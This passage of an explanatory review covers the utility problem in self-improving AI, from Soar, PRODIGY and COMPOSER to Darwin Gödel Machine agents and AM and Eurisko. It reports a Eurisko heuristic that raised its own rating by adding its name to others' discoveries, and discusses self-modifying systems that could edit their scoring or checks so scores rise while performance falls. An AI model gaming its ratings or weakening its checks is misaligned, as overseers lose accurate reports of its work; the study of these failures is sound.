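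These visits create no partial matches, so the measure used for Dispatcher-Soar would have missed them. Doorenbos says that such counts leave out work that turned out to be very significant in his programs. The flat 1992 curve was therefore accurate for what it counted but made matching as a whole look better than it was. The visits may also partly explain the rise in time per decision, although that figure included other work, such as building chunks.

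The remedy was to disconnect a rule's condition from incoming facts while the rule's earlier conditions had no match, and to reconnect it when they did. Doorenbos called this right unlinking. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* added left unlinking, which disconnects a condition from earlier partial matches while no fact could satisfy it. Rete with both changes is called Rete/UL. It finds the same matches as Rete, and with 100,000 rules it found them about a hundred times faster. The growth in match time disappeared in six of the seven programs and became much smaller in the seventh. One classifier went on to learn more than a million rules without a significant increase in match time.

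Doorenbos also compared how long each program took to solve a set of test problems before and after learning. A figure below one means that learning made the program slower:

| Program | Main purpose of learning | Speedup with Rete | Speedup with Rete/UL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Speed | 0.49 | 4.33 |
| Dispatcher | Speed | 0.72 | 3.40 |
| Merle | Speed | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| Sched | Speed | 0.06 | 1.29 |
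| SCA-Fixed | Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| SCA-Random | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Radar | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With Rete, every program had a utility problem, and five of them became more than ten times slower. Dispatcher-Soar was about five times faster after 10,000 chunks, but after 100,000 it was slower than an untrained program. This comparison is rough, because Doorenbos used a later version of Soar and different test problems. With Rete/UL, all four programs that learned to gain speed ended up faster than they began. The classifiers remained slower, which matters less because they learn to improve their accuracy. Assembler's result is the least surprising, since its test problems came from its training set. That choice suited the program, which was meant to assemble the same circuit board many times.

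This is the strongest evidence in the old literature against the view that self-improvement has inherently negative returns. The learning method was the same in both columns, and changing the matching algorithm turned a loss into a gain, so the loss was not inherent to learning. This is also a reason for caution about older results, because many papers that reported a utility problem did not say which matching algorithm they used. PRODIGY matched each of its rules separately. When Doorenbos and Manuela Veloso gave it a matcher that shared work between rules, matching became up to twice as fast, and in one case the utility problem went away. PRODIGY's filter had probably thrown out some rules that would have been worth keeping with a better matcher.

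But the gains with Rete/UL were not large. A hundred thousand rules made Sched only 29% faster and Dispatcher-Soar three to four times faster. Rete/UL also doesn't guarantee efficient matching, and Doorenbos conjectured, without proving it, that no algorithm can do so for any rule language flexible enough to test arbitrary combinations of facts. A person found and removed the bottleneck, since the programs could add rules but could not redesign Rete.

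### How far a better matcher moves the break-even point

The eight-step problem from the previous section gives an idea of how much the form of the growth matters. There, rules that cut the search from 6,561 states to 2,000 stopped paying for themselves at 228. Suppose instead that the whole library adds 0.1 × ln K units to the one unit for handling each state, where K is the number of rules. The break-even condition is then

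2,000 × (1 + 0.1 × ln K) = 6,561

which gives ln K ≈ 22.8 and K ≈ 8 billion. A library of 1,000 rules, which took 22,000 units of computation per problem before, now takes about 3,400.

The logarithm is only an illustration, because Doorenbos did not establish a general law of that form. It shows how a limit can exist in principle but not matter in practice. Redundant rules are still a loss, but a tiny one. The 101st rule now adds about two units to the problem instead of 20, and the millionth adds 0.0002.

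A large library slows programs even less when they consult it only once per problem, as the figures for case-based reasoning showed. Their problem is more often choosing the wrong case, which can waste a good deal of planning even when the search is fast. Laurie Ihrig and Subbarao Kambhampati addressed this in the 1990s with DERSNLP+EBL, a planner that stored the decisions behind its old plans and replayed them on similar new problems. When a replay failed, the planner worked out why and used the explanation to avoid retrieving that case in similar circumstances. It also limited what it stored by splitting large problems into single goals and keeping a case with several goals only when the smaller cases could not be combined. In the evaluation, the planner did better when it learned from its failures.

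### Holder's claim that learners peak and decline

Holder took the opposite view, that the rise and fall in performance he had found in planners, decision trees and neural networks is typical of learning in general. A second planner that learned macro-operators ended at 76% of its peak speed, compared with 67% for the first. According to Doorenbos, Holder proposed turning off learning once performance reached a peak or some desired level.

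The planners are weak support for so broad a claim. Macro-operators widen the search as they accumulate, and Holder's planner could not adequately reject the bad ones. Doorenbos also objects that limiting learning solves the utility problem by preventing a system from ever acquiring large amounts of knowledge. A program that had stopped learning at its performance peak under Rete would never have reached the library sizes at which Rete/UL was most useful.

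The neural networks are more interesting because they have no rules to match. But Holder acknowledged that the causes differed, since his networks did not slow down but lost accuracy by overfitting their training examples. Two curves with the same shape are weak evidence of a common mechanism, especially when one measures speed and the other accuracy.

Later work also showed that a decline in accuracy does not prove that a learner has reached its limit. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new examples first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found the same pattern in modern neural networks, both for larger models and, under some conditions, for longer training.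 A learner that followed Holder's advice could therefore stop at the first peak in accuracy and miss a higher one. Double descent does not occur in every setting, and Nakkiran and colleagues also found cases in which adding training data made a model worse, so Holder was right that more learning can do harm.

### Learning stored in weights

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each stage. A network of a given size and design does the same amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length whether it has trained on a thousand examples or a billion. Learning therefore adds no computation to each use, unless the designers enlarge the network to make room for it. In this respect the utility problem was specific to programs that keep their knowledge as separate items. Language-model agents that also keep notes in text do have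 such items to store and search.

Storing knowledge as separate items has an advantage, though. Adding a chunk to Soar leaves the other chunks unchanged, while training a network on something new changes weights that its earlier abilities depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the danger in 1989 by training a small network on addition problems involving the number one, then on problems involving two. The network rapidly lost the ability to do the first set, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

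Large language models can also lose abilities when developers train them further on a narrow task, but how much they lose depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had shifted the model's distribution of answers on the new task.

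Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by restricting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Restricting the weights leaves less room for new learning, and rehearsing takes computation that would otherwise go into the new task. If a network had to rehearse a fixed share of what it had already learned each time it learned something new, the computation needed would grow as it learned more. That would also be a form of upkeep, but it would happen during training, whereas PRODIGY's upkeep happens every time it makes a choice.

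## What a test of each change prevents, and what it costs

Suppose a program can measure exactly how much a change helps or hurts its performance, including the upkeep it requires, and can undo the change if it hurts. The program then never has to end up worse than it started, except for the time it spends testing. That time is also limited, because the program can stop testing once it no longer finds changes worth keeping.

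Such a program would have removed the redundant 101st rule in the eight-step problem. Returns can therefore stay negative only if the test is faulty or the program cannot undo the change. A test is faulty if it measures the wrong thing, such as performance on problems the program is no longer given. A network cannot undo a change if it overwrites its weights without keeping a copy.

This is a strong argument against inherently negative returns, but it doesn't support the fourth step of Good's argument. Discarding harmful changes keeps performance from falling but doesn't determine whether the gains grow or shrink. A program that rejects every harmful change may also run out of helpful ones, after which its performance stays level indefinitely.

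### The faults in PRODIGY's test

PRODIGY's filter relied on a running record of how long each rule took to match and how much time it appeared to save. The lack of an evaluation signal therefore can't explain every slowdown in the old programs, though it fits the Soar experiments, in which the programs kept every chunk.

In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) identified two faults in this account. PRODIGY directly measured the effort of matching a rule, but it estimated the rule's savings from a single example and credited the rule with that amount every time it applied. Suppose a rule takes 10 units of effort to match and was learned from an unusually hard problem, where it saved 1,000 units of search. If it saves only 5 units on a typical problem, it slows the planner there, yet PRODIGY's account shows a gain of 990 units each time.

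PRODIGY also treated its rules as if they did not interact. Suppose two rules avoid the same 20 units of search and each takes 12 units to match. Either rule alone saves 8 units. PRODIGY credits each with the full 20, so it calculates a total gain of 16. In fact, the planner spends 24 units on matching to avoid 20 units of search, for a net loss of 4.

According to Gratch and DeJong, these simplifications could leave a planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning, though PRODIGY did much better than that in Minton's own domains. PRODIGY did estimate each rule's value from experience, though from too little of it, so the view that symbolic programs failed because they lacked a learned evaluation signal needs correcting.

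### COMPOSER's statistical test

Gratch and DeJong kept PRODIGY's planner and its way of proposing rules, and changed only how the program decided which rules to adopt. Their program, COMPOSER, worked as follows:

1. It took a training problem, chosen at random from the kind the planner would face, and solved it with the rules adopted so far.
2. During the search it also matched every candidate rule and noted what the rule would have done, without acting on it.
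3. Afterwards it found the parts of the search that each candidate would have avoided. The time spent there, minus the candidate's match cost, was the candidate's utility on that problem.
4. It averaged each candidate's utility over the problems so far, and checked whether the average was reliably above or below zero.
5. It discarded candidates that were reliably harmful. If any were reliably helpful, it adopted the one with the highest average and threw away its statistics on the rest, because they described a planner that no longer existed.
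6. It went on to the next problem until it ran out.

COMPOSER accounts for interactions between rules by throwing away its old statistics after it adopts one. In the example of the two overlapping rules, it adopts one and then measures the other again. With the first rule in place, the second avoids no search and takes 12 units to match, so COMPOSER discards it.

To decide when an average was reliable, COMPOSER used a rule from sequential statistics. If X is the average utility over n problems and V² is the variance, it stopped sampling when

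n > a² × V² / X²

where a depends on the required confidence. At the 90% that Gratch and DeJong chose, a is about 1.645. A rule that saves 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, needs 68 problems. If it saves only 1 second, with the same spread, it needs 271.

Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four rivals in three domains, using 100 training problems and 100 test problems and repeating most of the experiment eight times. After 100 training problems, COMPOSER's planners were the fastest in every domain. The most telling result came from BIN-WORLD, where no available rule seemed to help. COMPOSER adopted no rules there, and its planner took about 346 seconds on the test problems, the same as without learning. PRODIGY's original test and two variants of it kept a rule that took a lot of time to evaluate, and their planners took around 6,000 seconds. The same learning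 module proposed the candidate rules for all of these systems, so the difference came from the tests alone.

The two variants used Etzioni's idea that rules with nonrecursive explanations are the useful ones. The version that kept every such rule did worst in all three domains. The best rules had nonrecursive explanations, but so did many harmful ones, including the one that did the most harm in BIN-WORLD, so evidently a rule's effect still had to be measured.

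COMPOSER had to match its candidates during training without getting any benefit from them. The fourth system compared with it, based on Russell Greiner and William Cohen's PALO method, offered a stricter guarantee but needed even more training. It adopted no rules within 100 problems. In one domain it eventually found a better planner than COMPOSER did, but only after a very large number of examples and a very long learning time.

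A test of this kind can also find gains that experts have missed. In *Adaptive Problem-Solving for Large-Scale Scheduling Problems*, Gratch and Chien applied COMPOSER to a NASA scheduler that assigns satellites to ground antennas. The scheduler's developers had already given it an expert strategy. COMPOSER found strategies that improved on the expert one by 50% on average, and by 70% in the best case.

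Gratch and Chien also state what the method needs: changes it can explore step by step, many representative problems, trials that take little effort, and enough later use to make up for the effort of learning. A weekly antenna schedule meets these conditions. They would be much harder to meet for a change to how a system designs its successor, if each trial meant building a successor.

### Why small gains are expensive to confirm

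COMPOSER's stopping rule implies that testing also has diminishing returns. The number of trials required is inversely proportional to the square of the average gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number of trials.

The same holds for tasks that a system either passes or fails. Suppose two versions of a system each succeed about half the time, and someone runs each version n times. The difference between their success rates has a standard error of √(0.5 / n). By the usual convention, a difference counts as more than chance if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a difference d, that requires

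n = 0.5 × (1.96 / d)²

| Difference in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 770 |
| 2 points | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 19,200 |
| Half a point | 76,800 |

Even these numbers of runs are too small for a reliable test. With 770 runs, a true gain of 5 points would reach the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,570 runs.

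A 5-point improvement yields 125 times as much gain per test run as a 1-point improvement. If a self-improving system finds its large gains first, each later gain will take far more test runs to confirm, even if new ideas remain just as easy to produce. A system that tries many changes also gets more false positives. Among 100 changes with no effect, two or three will pass as improvements by luck. The version of COMPOSER in the NASA work guards against this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates, which makes each test even longer.

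Running the versions with and without a change on the same problems reduces the testing needed by removing some of the noise, as COMPOSER did by estimating each rule's effect within a single search. A system can also test several changes together, but a harmful change can then go unnoticed among helpful ones. The choice of measure matters even more. If running times vary by 2% from one run to the next, about 31 runs per version are enough to confirm a 1% gain in speed.

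### Learned value functions

PRODIGY and COMPOSER decided once, for the whole planner, whether an item was worth keeping. A program can instead learn how useful each option is in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, such an estimate is called a value function. It predicts the total future reward from a state, or from taking an action in that state. After each step, the program shifts its prediction toward the reward it just received plus its prediction for the next state, so good estimates spread backwards from the goal.

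An accurate value function removes most of the harm that a useless macro-operator does. In the eight-step problem, one useless macro made a blind search ten times larger. A solver with accurate estimates compares its options at each step and picks the best, making 24 comparisons without the macro and 32 with it.

But the program has to learn those estimates first, and a bad macro can slow it down in the meantime. Amy McGovern, Richard Sutton and Andrew Fagg found in 1997 that macro-actions, reinforcement learning's counterpart to macro-operators, could speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how well they suited the task. A macro-action commits the learner to a course for several steps, and if that course leads away from the goal, the learner spends its early trials in the wrong places. Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone reported in 2008 that standard methods of adding such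 actions helped only in limited contexts.

So a learned evaluation signal doesn't eliminate this form of the utility problem, but it confines much of the damage to the learning period. The experiments used small simulated tasks, so they provide little evidence about how a large neural network would perform with a growing set of options.

### From proof to trial

A proof that a change is beneficial would make repeated trials unnecessary. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that relies on such proofs. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it, the machine may rewrite its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved a suitable statement of benefit. PRODIGY proved only that its rules were correct, which is much easier than proving that a rewrite is worth having.

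Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for example, might help a program in one setup and hinder it in another. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces proof with trials. It starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The model stays fixed, and the agent may change only the program around it, including its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps.

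In each round, the system picks an earlier agent, favoring those with high scores and few working descendants. A second language model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then makes the change to its own code, which produces a new agent. The system tests each new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents get another 140 tasks.

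After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 51.3% of the agents it produced could still edit code, so the system discarded nearly half of its changes.

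The experiment could test only for large gains because testing was expensive. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, confirming a single one-point gain would take 19,200 runs of each version and cost about $224,000, ten times as much as the entire experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
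|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version that always builds on its latest working agent comes closest to a learner that accumulates changes without a utility test. It rejects agents that can no longer edit code but builds on any other agent, however poorly it performs, and it gained almost nothing.

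Always building on the best agent worked much better, but not as well as keeping a varied archive. Two ancestors of the final winner on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. Discarding them immediately would also have lost their descendants, including the winner. A strict test that discards harmful changes protects present performance, but it can also leave the system stuck where no single step is an improvement. With an archive, the system can explore from a worse version while keeping the best one available.

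In the version most relevant to recursive self-improvement, the starting agent makes every change, so later agents can get better at the benchmark but not at changing agents. This version reached 39%, compared with 50% for the full system, which suggests some recursive benefit. But a run of it cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run of the full system, so part of the difference may come from spending more. The 11-point gap is also only just over two standard errors, even with 200 tasks per version.

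The benchmarks also counted only successes and left out running costs, so they measured the savings in Minton's definition of utility but not the match cost. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents were more expensive to run than the starting agent. Some of the improvements consisted of attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best answer, which may well be worth the money.

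### Systems that followed

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, chooses which agent to modify based on the results of all that agent's descendants instead of its own score alone. An agent that performs modestly but produces strong successors can therefore rank highly. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of trials.

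Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, tried to get more from each trial. Their system compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before it proposes a change. They gave their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 changes, starting from the same agent:

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
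|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The SWE-bench runs took 93 and 96 hours on eight high-end processors, and the Polyglot runs took 44 and 40 hours. On SWE-bench, the 5-point gap between the two systems is three tasks. If the results are independent, the gap's standard error is about 8 points, so even the 10-point gain over the starting agent could be luck. The Polyglot gains are too large to be luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of separate runs, and that good evidence about a failure does not guarantee a good repair.

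AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on problems where testing takes less effort and is more precise. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. One of its discoveries sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their overall training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this was a small case of an AI system helping to produce its successors. A timer was enough to confirm the improvement, so it is a poor guide to changes whose benefit is hard to measure.

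### Gains that stay on the test

A system that selects changes by their scores will partly select for luck. Suppose 40 agents each have a true success rate of 20% and attempt 60 tasks. The highest score among them would be about 31% on average, even though the agents are equally good.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results may include an effect of this kind. On the tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38% and the starting agent scored 14%. On the full benchmark, they scored 30.7% and 14.2%. About two-thirds of the gain remained, so much of the measured improvement was real, but a system that relied on its own test scores would have overestimated its progress by almost half.

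The benchmark's hidden tests could also have leaked through the model that suggested improvements, because it could see the tests for tasks that an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified agents by hand and found no sign of answers tailored to those tests.

The gains transferred very unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. With the same model, the best Polyglot agent scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent, a difference of about three tasks in 225. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested agents evolved on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The agent from their own system rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the one from the Huxley-Gödel Machine fell to 13.3%. That fall is small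 enough to be chance, but the agent's 27-point gain on Polyglot had brought no visible benefit on SWE-bench Pro.

### Gains that harm later learning

A change can really improve a system's current performance and still leave it less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. They illustrate it with a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by fitting a polynomial curve. Whenever a more flexible curve seems useful, the learner raises the maximum degree by one. Each increase improves the fit or leaves it unchanged. But a curve of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 distinct points, including random ones, so a perfect fit gives no assurance that the learner will classify the next point correctly.

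Wang and colleagues' general result is that a self-modifying system keeps a worst-case guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. Tadepalli and Natarajan had given a related guarantee, in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, for programs that learn control rules. The number of examples these programs need grows with the logarithm of the number of possible problem solvers. That guarantee also assumes a limited set of possible solvers, which a self-modifying system might keep enlarging.

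Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept a change only if it passes two checks:

- The error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The new predictors must stay within a set whose VC dimension does not exceed a cap, fixed in advance according to the amount of data.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor within the cap has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, that limit is 20. To get below 10%, the system has to raise the cap, and it then needs proportionately more validation data to keep ε the same. The supply of data therefore also limits how far the system can safely improve under this scheme.

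The result is about guarantees, so it does not predict that systems without a cap will fail. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory suggests. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes a system that values extra capacity for its own sake. The theory applies only when examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, which is rarely true for a system that acts in the world. The result does show that a series of changes can pass a test of present performance, however accurate, and still undermine later learning.

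The guarantee holds only as long as the system cannot weaken the checks. If it can edit them, something else has to check those edits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the related danger that a system might modify itself in ways that make it respond less to later correction.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided the regress because its designers kept the archive and the selection of agents outside its control. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to propose and apply improvements. A bad edit to that procedure should eventually lower the scores, as long as the scoring stays the same. But a bad edit to the scoring could raise the scores while performance fell.

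## Whether a system can gain from knowledge it derived itself

Even a perfect test can only choose among the changes that a system proposes. PRODIGY proposed only rules that it could prove from its descriptions of the domain and of its own problem solver, so it could not learn anything that those descriptions did not imply. Zito-Wolf points out that explanation-based learning, macro-operators and chunking all restate what a program already knows.

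Suppose the red blocks in some block-stacking world are slippery and the hand often drops them. If the description of that world doesn't mention this, PRODIGY cannot learn to avoid red blocks, however many it drops. A person would notice the pattern after a few accidents. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY also could not learn new concepts, such as "above" as a generalization of "on top of".

A learner of this kind can gain at most the search that it manages to avoid. With b choices at each of d steps, perfect rules reduce about bᵈ states to d, so the greatest possible speedup is bᵈ / d. With three choices per step and a machine that examines a million states per second, the figures are:

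| Steps in the solution | Greatest possible speedup | Time without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 820 | 0.007 seconds |
| 20 | 174 million | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 385,000 years |

With perfect rules, the program would solve the forty-step problem in 40 millionths of a second. It would have learned only what its description already implied, but it could now solve a problem that had been out of reach. PRODIGY achieved this on a small scale. In Etzioni's data, its rules let the planner finish the 12 block-stacking problems that had exceeded the time limit.

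Few learners will get close to the maximum possible gain from knowledge they derive themselves. PRODIGY could learn from a problem only after solving it, so it depended on easy problems that yielded rules for hard ones. For many difficult kinds of problem, nobody knows a short set of rules that removes most of the search.

### Consequences of known axioms

Mathematics shows how much a system could gain from deduction alone. Theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians mostly agreed on long ago, so proving one adds nothing new in the sense that PRODIGY learned nothing new. But finding proofs is still very hard, and AI systems have recently begun to find some that people had sought for decades.

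*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested this on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. The system could use only Lean's three standard axioms, so anything it proved followed from known axioms.

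Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without success.

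One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8) have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It succeeded in two of four attempts, and the cheaper of those two cost $405 and took 27 hours.

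Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI counts solutions found at any budget, with or without AI, so the 17 are not a model's score. They still suggest rapid progress. In January, AI attempts recorded in a database of Erdős problems had succeeded one to two percent of the time, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

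Astra's five proofs are almost certainly correct. A separate program confirmed that each one proves exactly the intended formal statement and reran it through the kernel. Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement matches Erdős's question, or that the answer matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about ten earlier results from Astra, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI had translated into Lean, but mathematicians have not yet properly worked out what the five proofs contain.

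The scores may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The most famous case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines long in Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the announcement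 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but expects that it will be hard for people to get from the proof to an understanding of it.

So a system can gain much from consequences of what it already knows. But these models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, not just the axioms, and solving a problem did not change the model that solved it. Designing a better AI system also depends on facts that no axiom implies, such as how a new training method performs on real data. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the Riemann proof resembles the mathematical work needed to improve AI models, but adds that nobody knows whether it foreshadows faster progress.

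### AM and Eurisko

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems, while in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder than answering it. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, worked only on finding questions, and proposed concepts and conjectures without proving anything.

AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for exploring them. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, ranked by how interesting they seemed. It took the top task and applied the relevant heuristics, which could add new concepts and tasks. One heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of a function. When AM applied it to the function that lists a number's divisors, it arrived at numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which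 have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. It also rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

After that, AM's new concepts became mostly worthless. Lenat concluded that this happened because heuristics suited to sets gave little guidance in number theory, and AM had no way to make new ones. In his next program, Eurisko, he stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so that heuristics could create, change and rate other heuristics. This made Eurisko much closer to recursive self-improvement than PRODIGY or Soar.

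Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. It simulated battles between its designs and arrived at the general heuristic that the best value for a feature is usually close to the extreme, but not at it. Lenat entered its fleet in the national tournament in 1981 and won, and won again in 1982 under changed rules. He had inspected the results after each night's run and removed bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

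The heuristics for changing heuristics did less well. They produced some useful rules, but each improvement led to too few others to keep the process going. One of the new heuristics soon reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Eurisko could edit the records on which its ratings depended, so a rule could earn a high rating without contributing anything.

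Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's early success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a short Lisp program about mathematics often gives another meaningful concept. For example, AM's test for whether two lists were equal compared their first elements and then did the same for the rest of each list. Removing the comparison of first elements turns this into a test for whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

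AM's heuristics, by contrast, were long pieces of code, and a small change to one almost always made it useless. Lenat designed a new language for Eurisko in which a heuristic consisted of many short entries, so that small changes would again be likely to produce something meaningful. On this account, much of what the programs appeared to discover was already implicit in a language that Lenat had chosen well. They stalled after exhausting the discoveries that the language made easy, because they could not design a better one.

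AM and Eurisko are rather weak evidence for any general conclusion. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that the published descriptions of AM did not match the program, and Lenat and Brown conceded that some heuristics had been left out. Lenat also helped select Eurisko's results, so it is difficult to say how much the program achieved alone.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Eurisko

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They drew different lessons from Eurisko.

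Yudkowsky was not surprised that Eurisko had stalled. It changed its heuristics by simple rules and by trial and error. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a human programmer ignore most possible changes to a program, so its access to its own heuristics was of little use. In his later terms, Eurisko's k was well below one, but a system that could program as well as its creators might have a k above one.

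Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson agreed. Lenat later founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it knew enough to learn by reading. If knowledge matters more than design, a system cannot gain much by redesigning itself. Hanson expected progress to come from a large stock of knowledge that many people and organizations build together.

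Language models are evidence for part of each view. They acquired their abilities from enormous amounts of human text, which supports Hanson on the importance of knowledge. But nobody entered that knowledge by hand, and it also made the models capable programmers that can now propose changes to software with much of the insight Eurisko lacked. Eurisko's failure is therefore poor evidence about such systems, though it does suggest that a system needs a great deal of outside knowledge before self-modification becomes productive.

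### Hall's bootstrap fallacy

According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), AM and Eurisko are the later programs that people most often mention in connection with the "bootstrap fallacy", a dictum among AI researchers that it is a fallacy to think a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a program could improve itself without limit.

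Much of the case against universality comes from experience with earlier programs. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement as a topic. For the next half-century, Hall says, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, reached the same kind of ceiling as AM and Eurisko.

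Hall also argues from inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some conclusions over others. Without such assumptions, a learner cannot generalize from its examples. Stronger assumptions make learning faster, but they narrow what a system can learn and make it more likely to get stuck on a solution that no small change improves. Any learner fast enough to be useful would then be too specialized to improve without limit.

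Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling example of a system that can keep learning. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and become attached to their assumptions. But others can try different assumptions, and the community eventually adopts those that fit some part of reality. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, and that community could in principle learn without limit.

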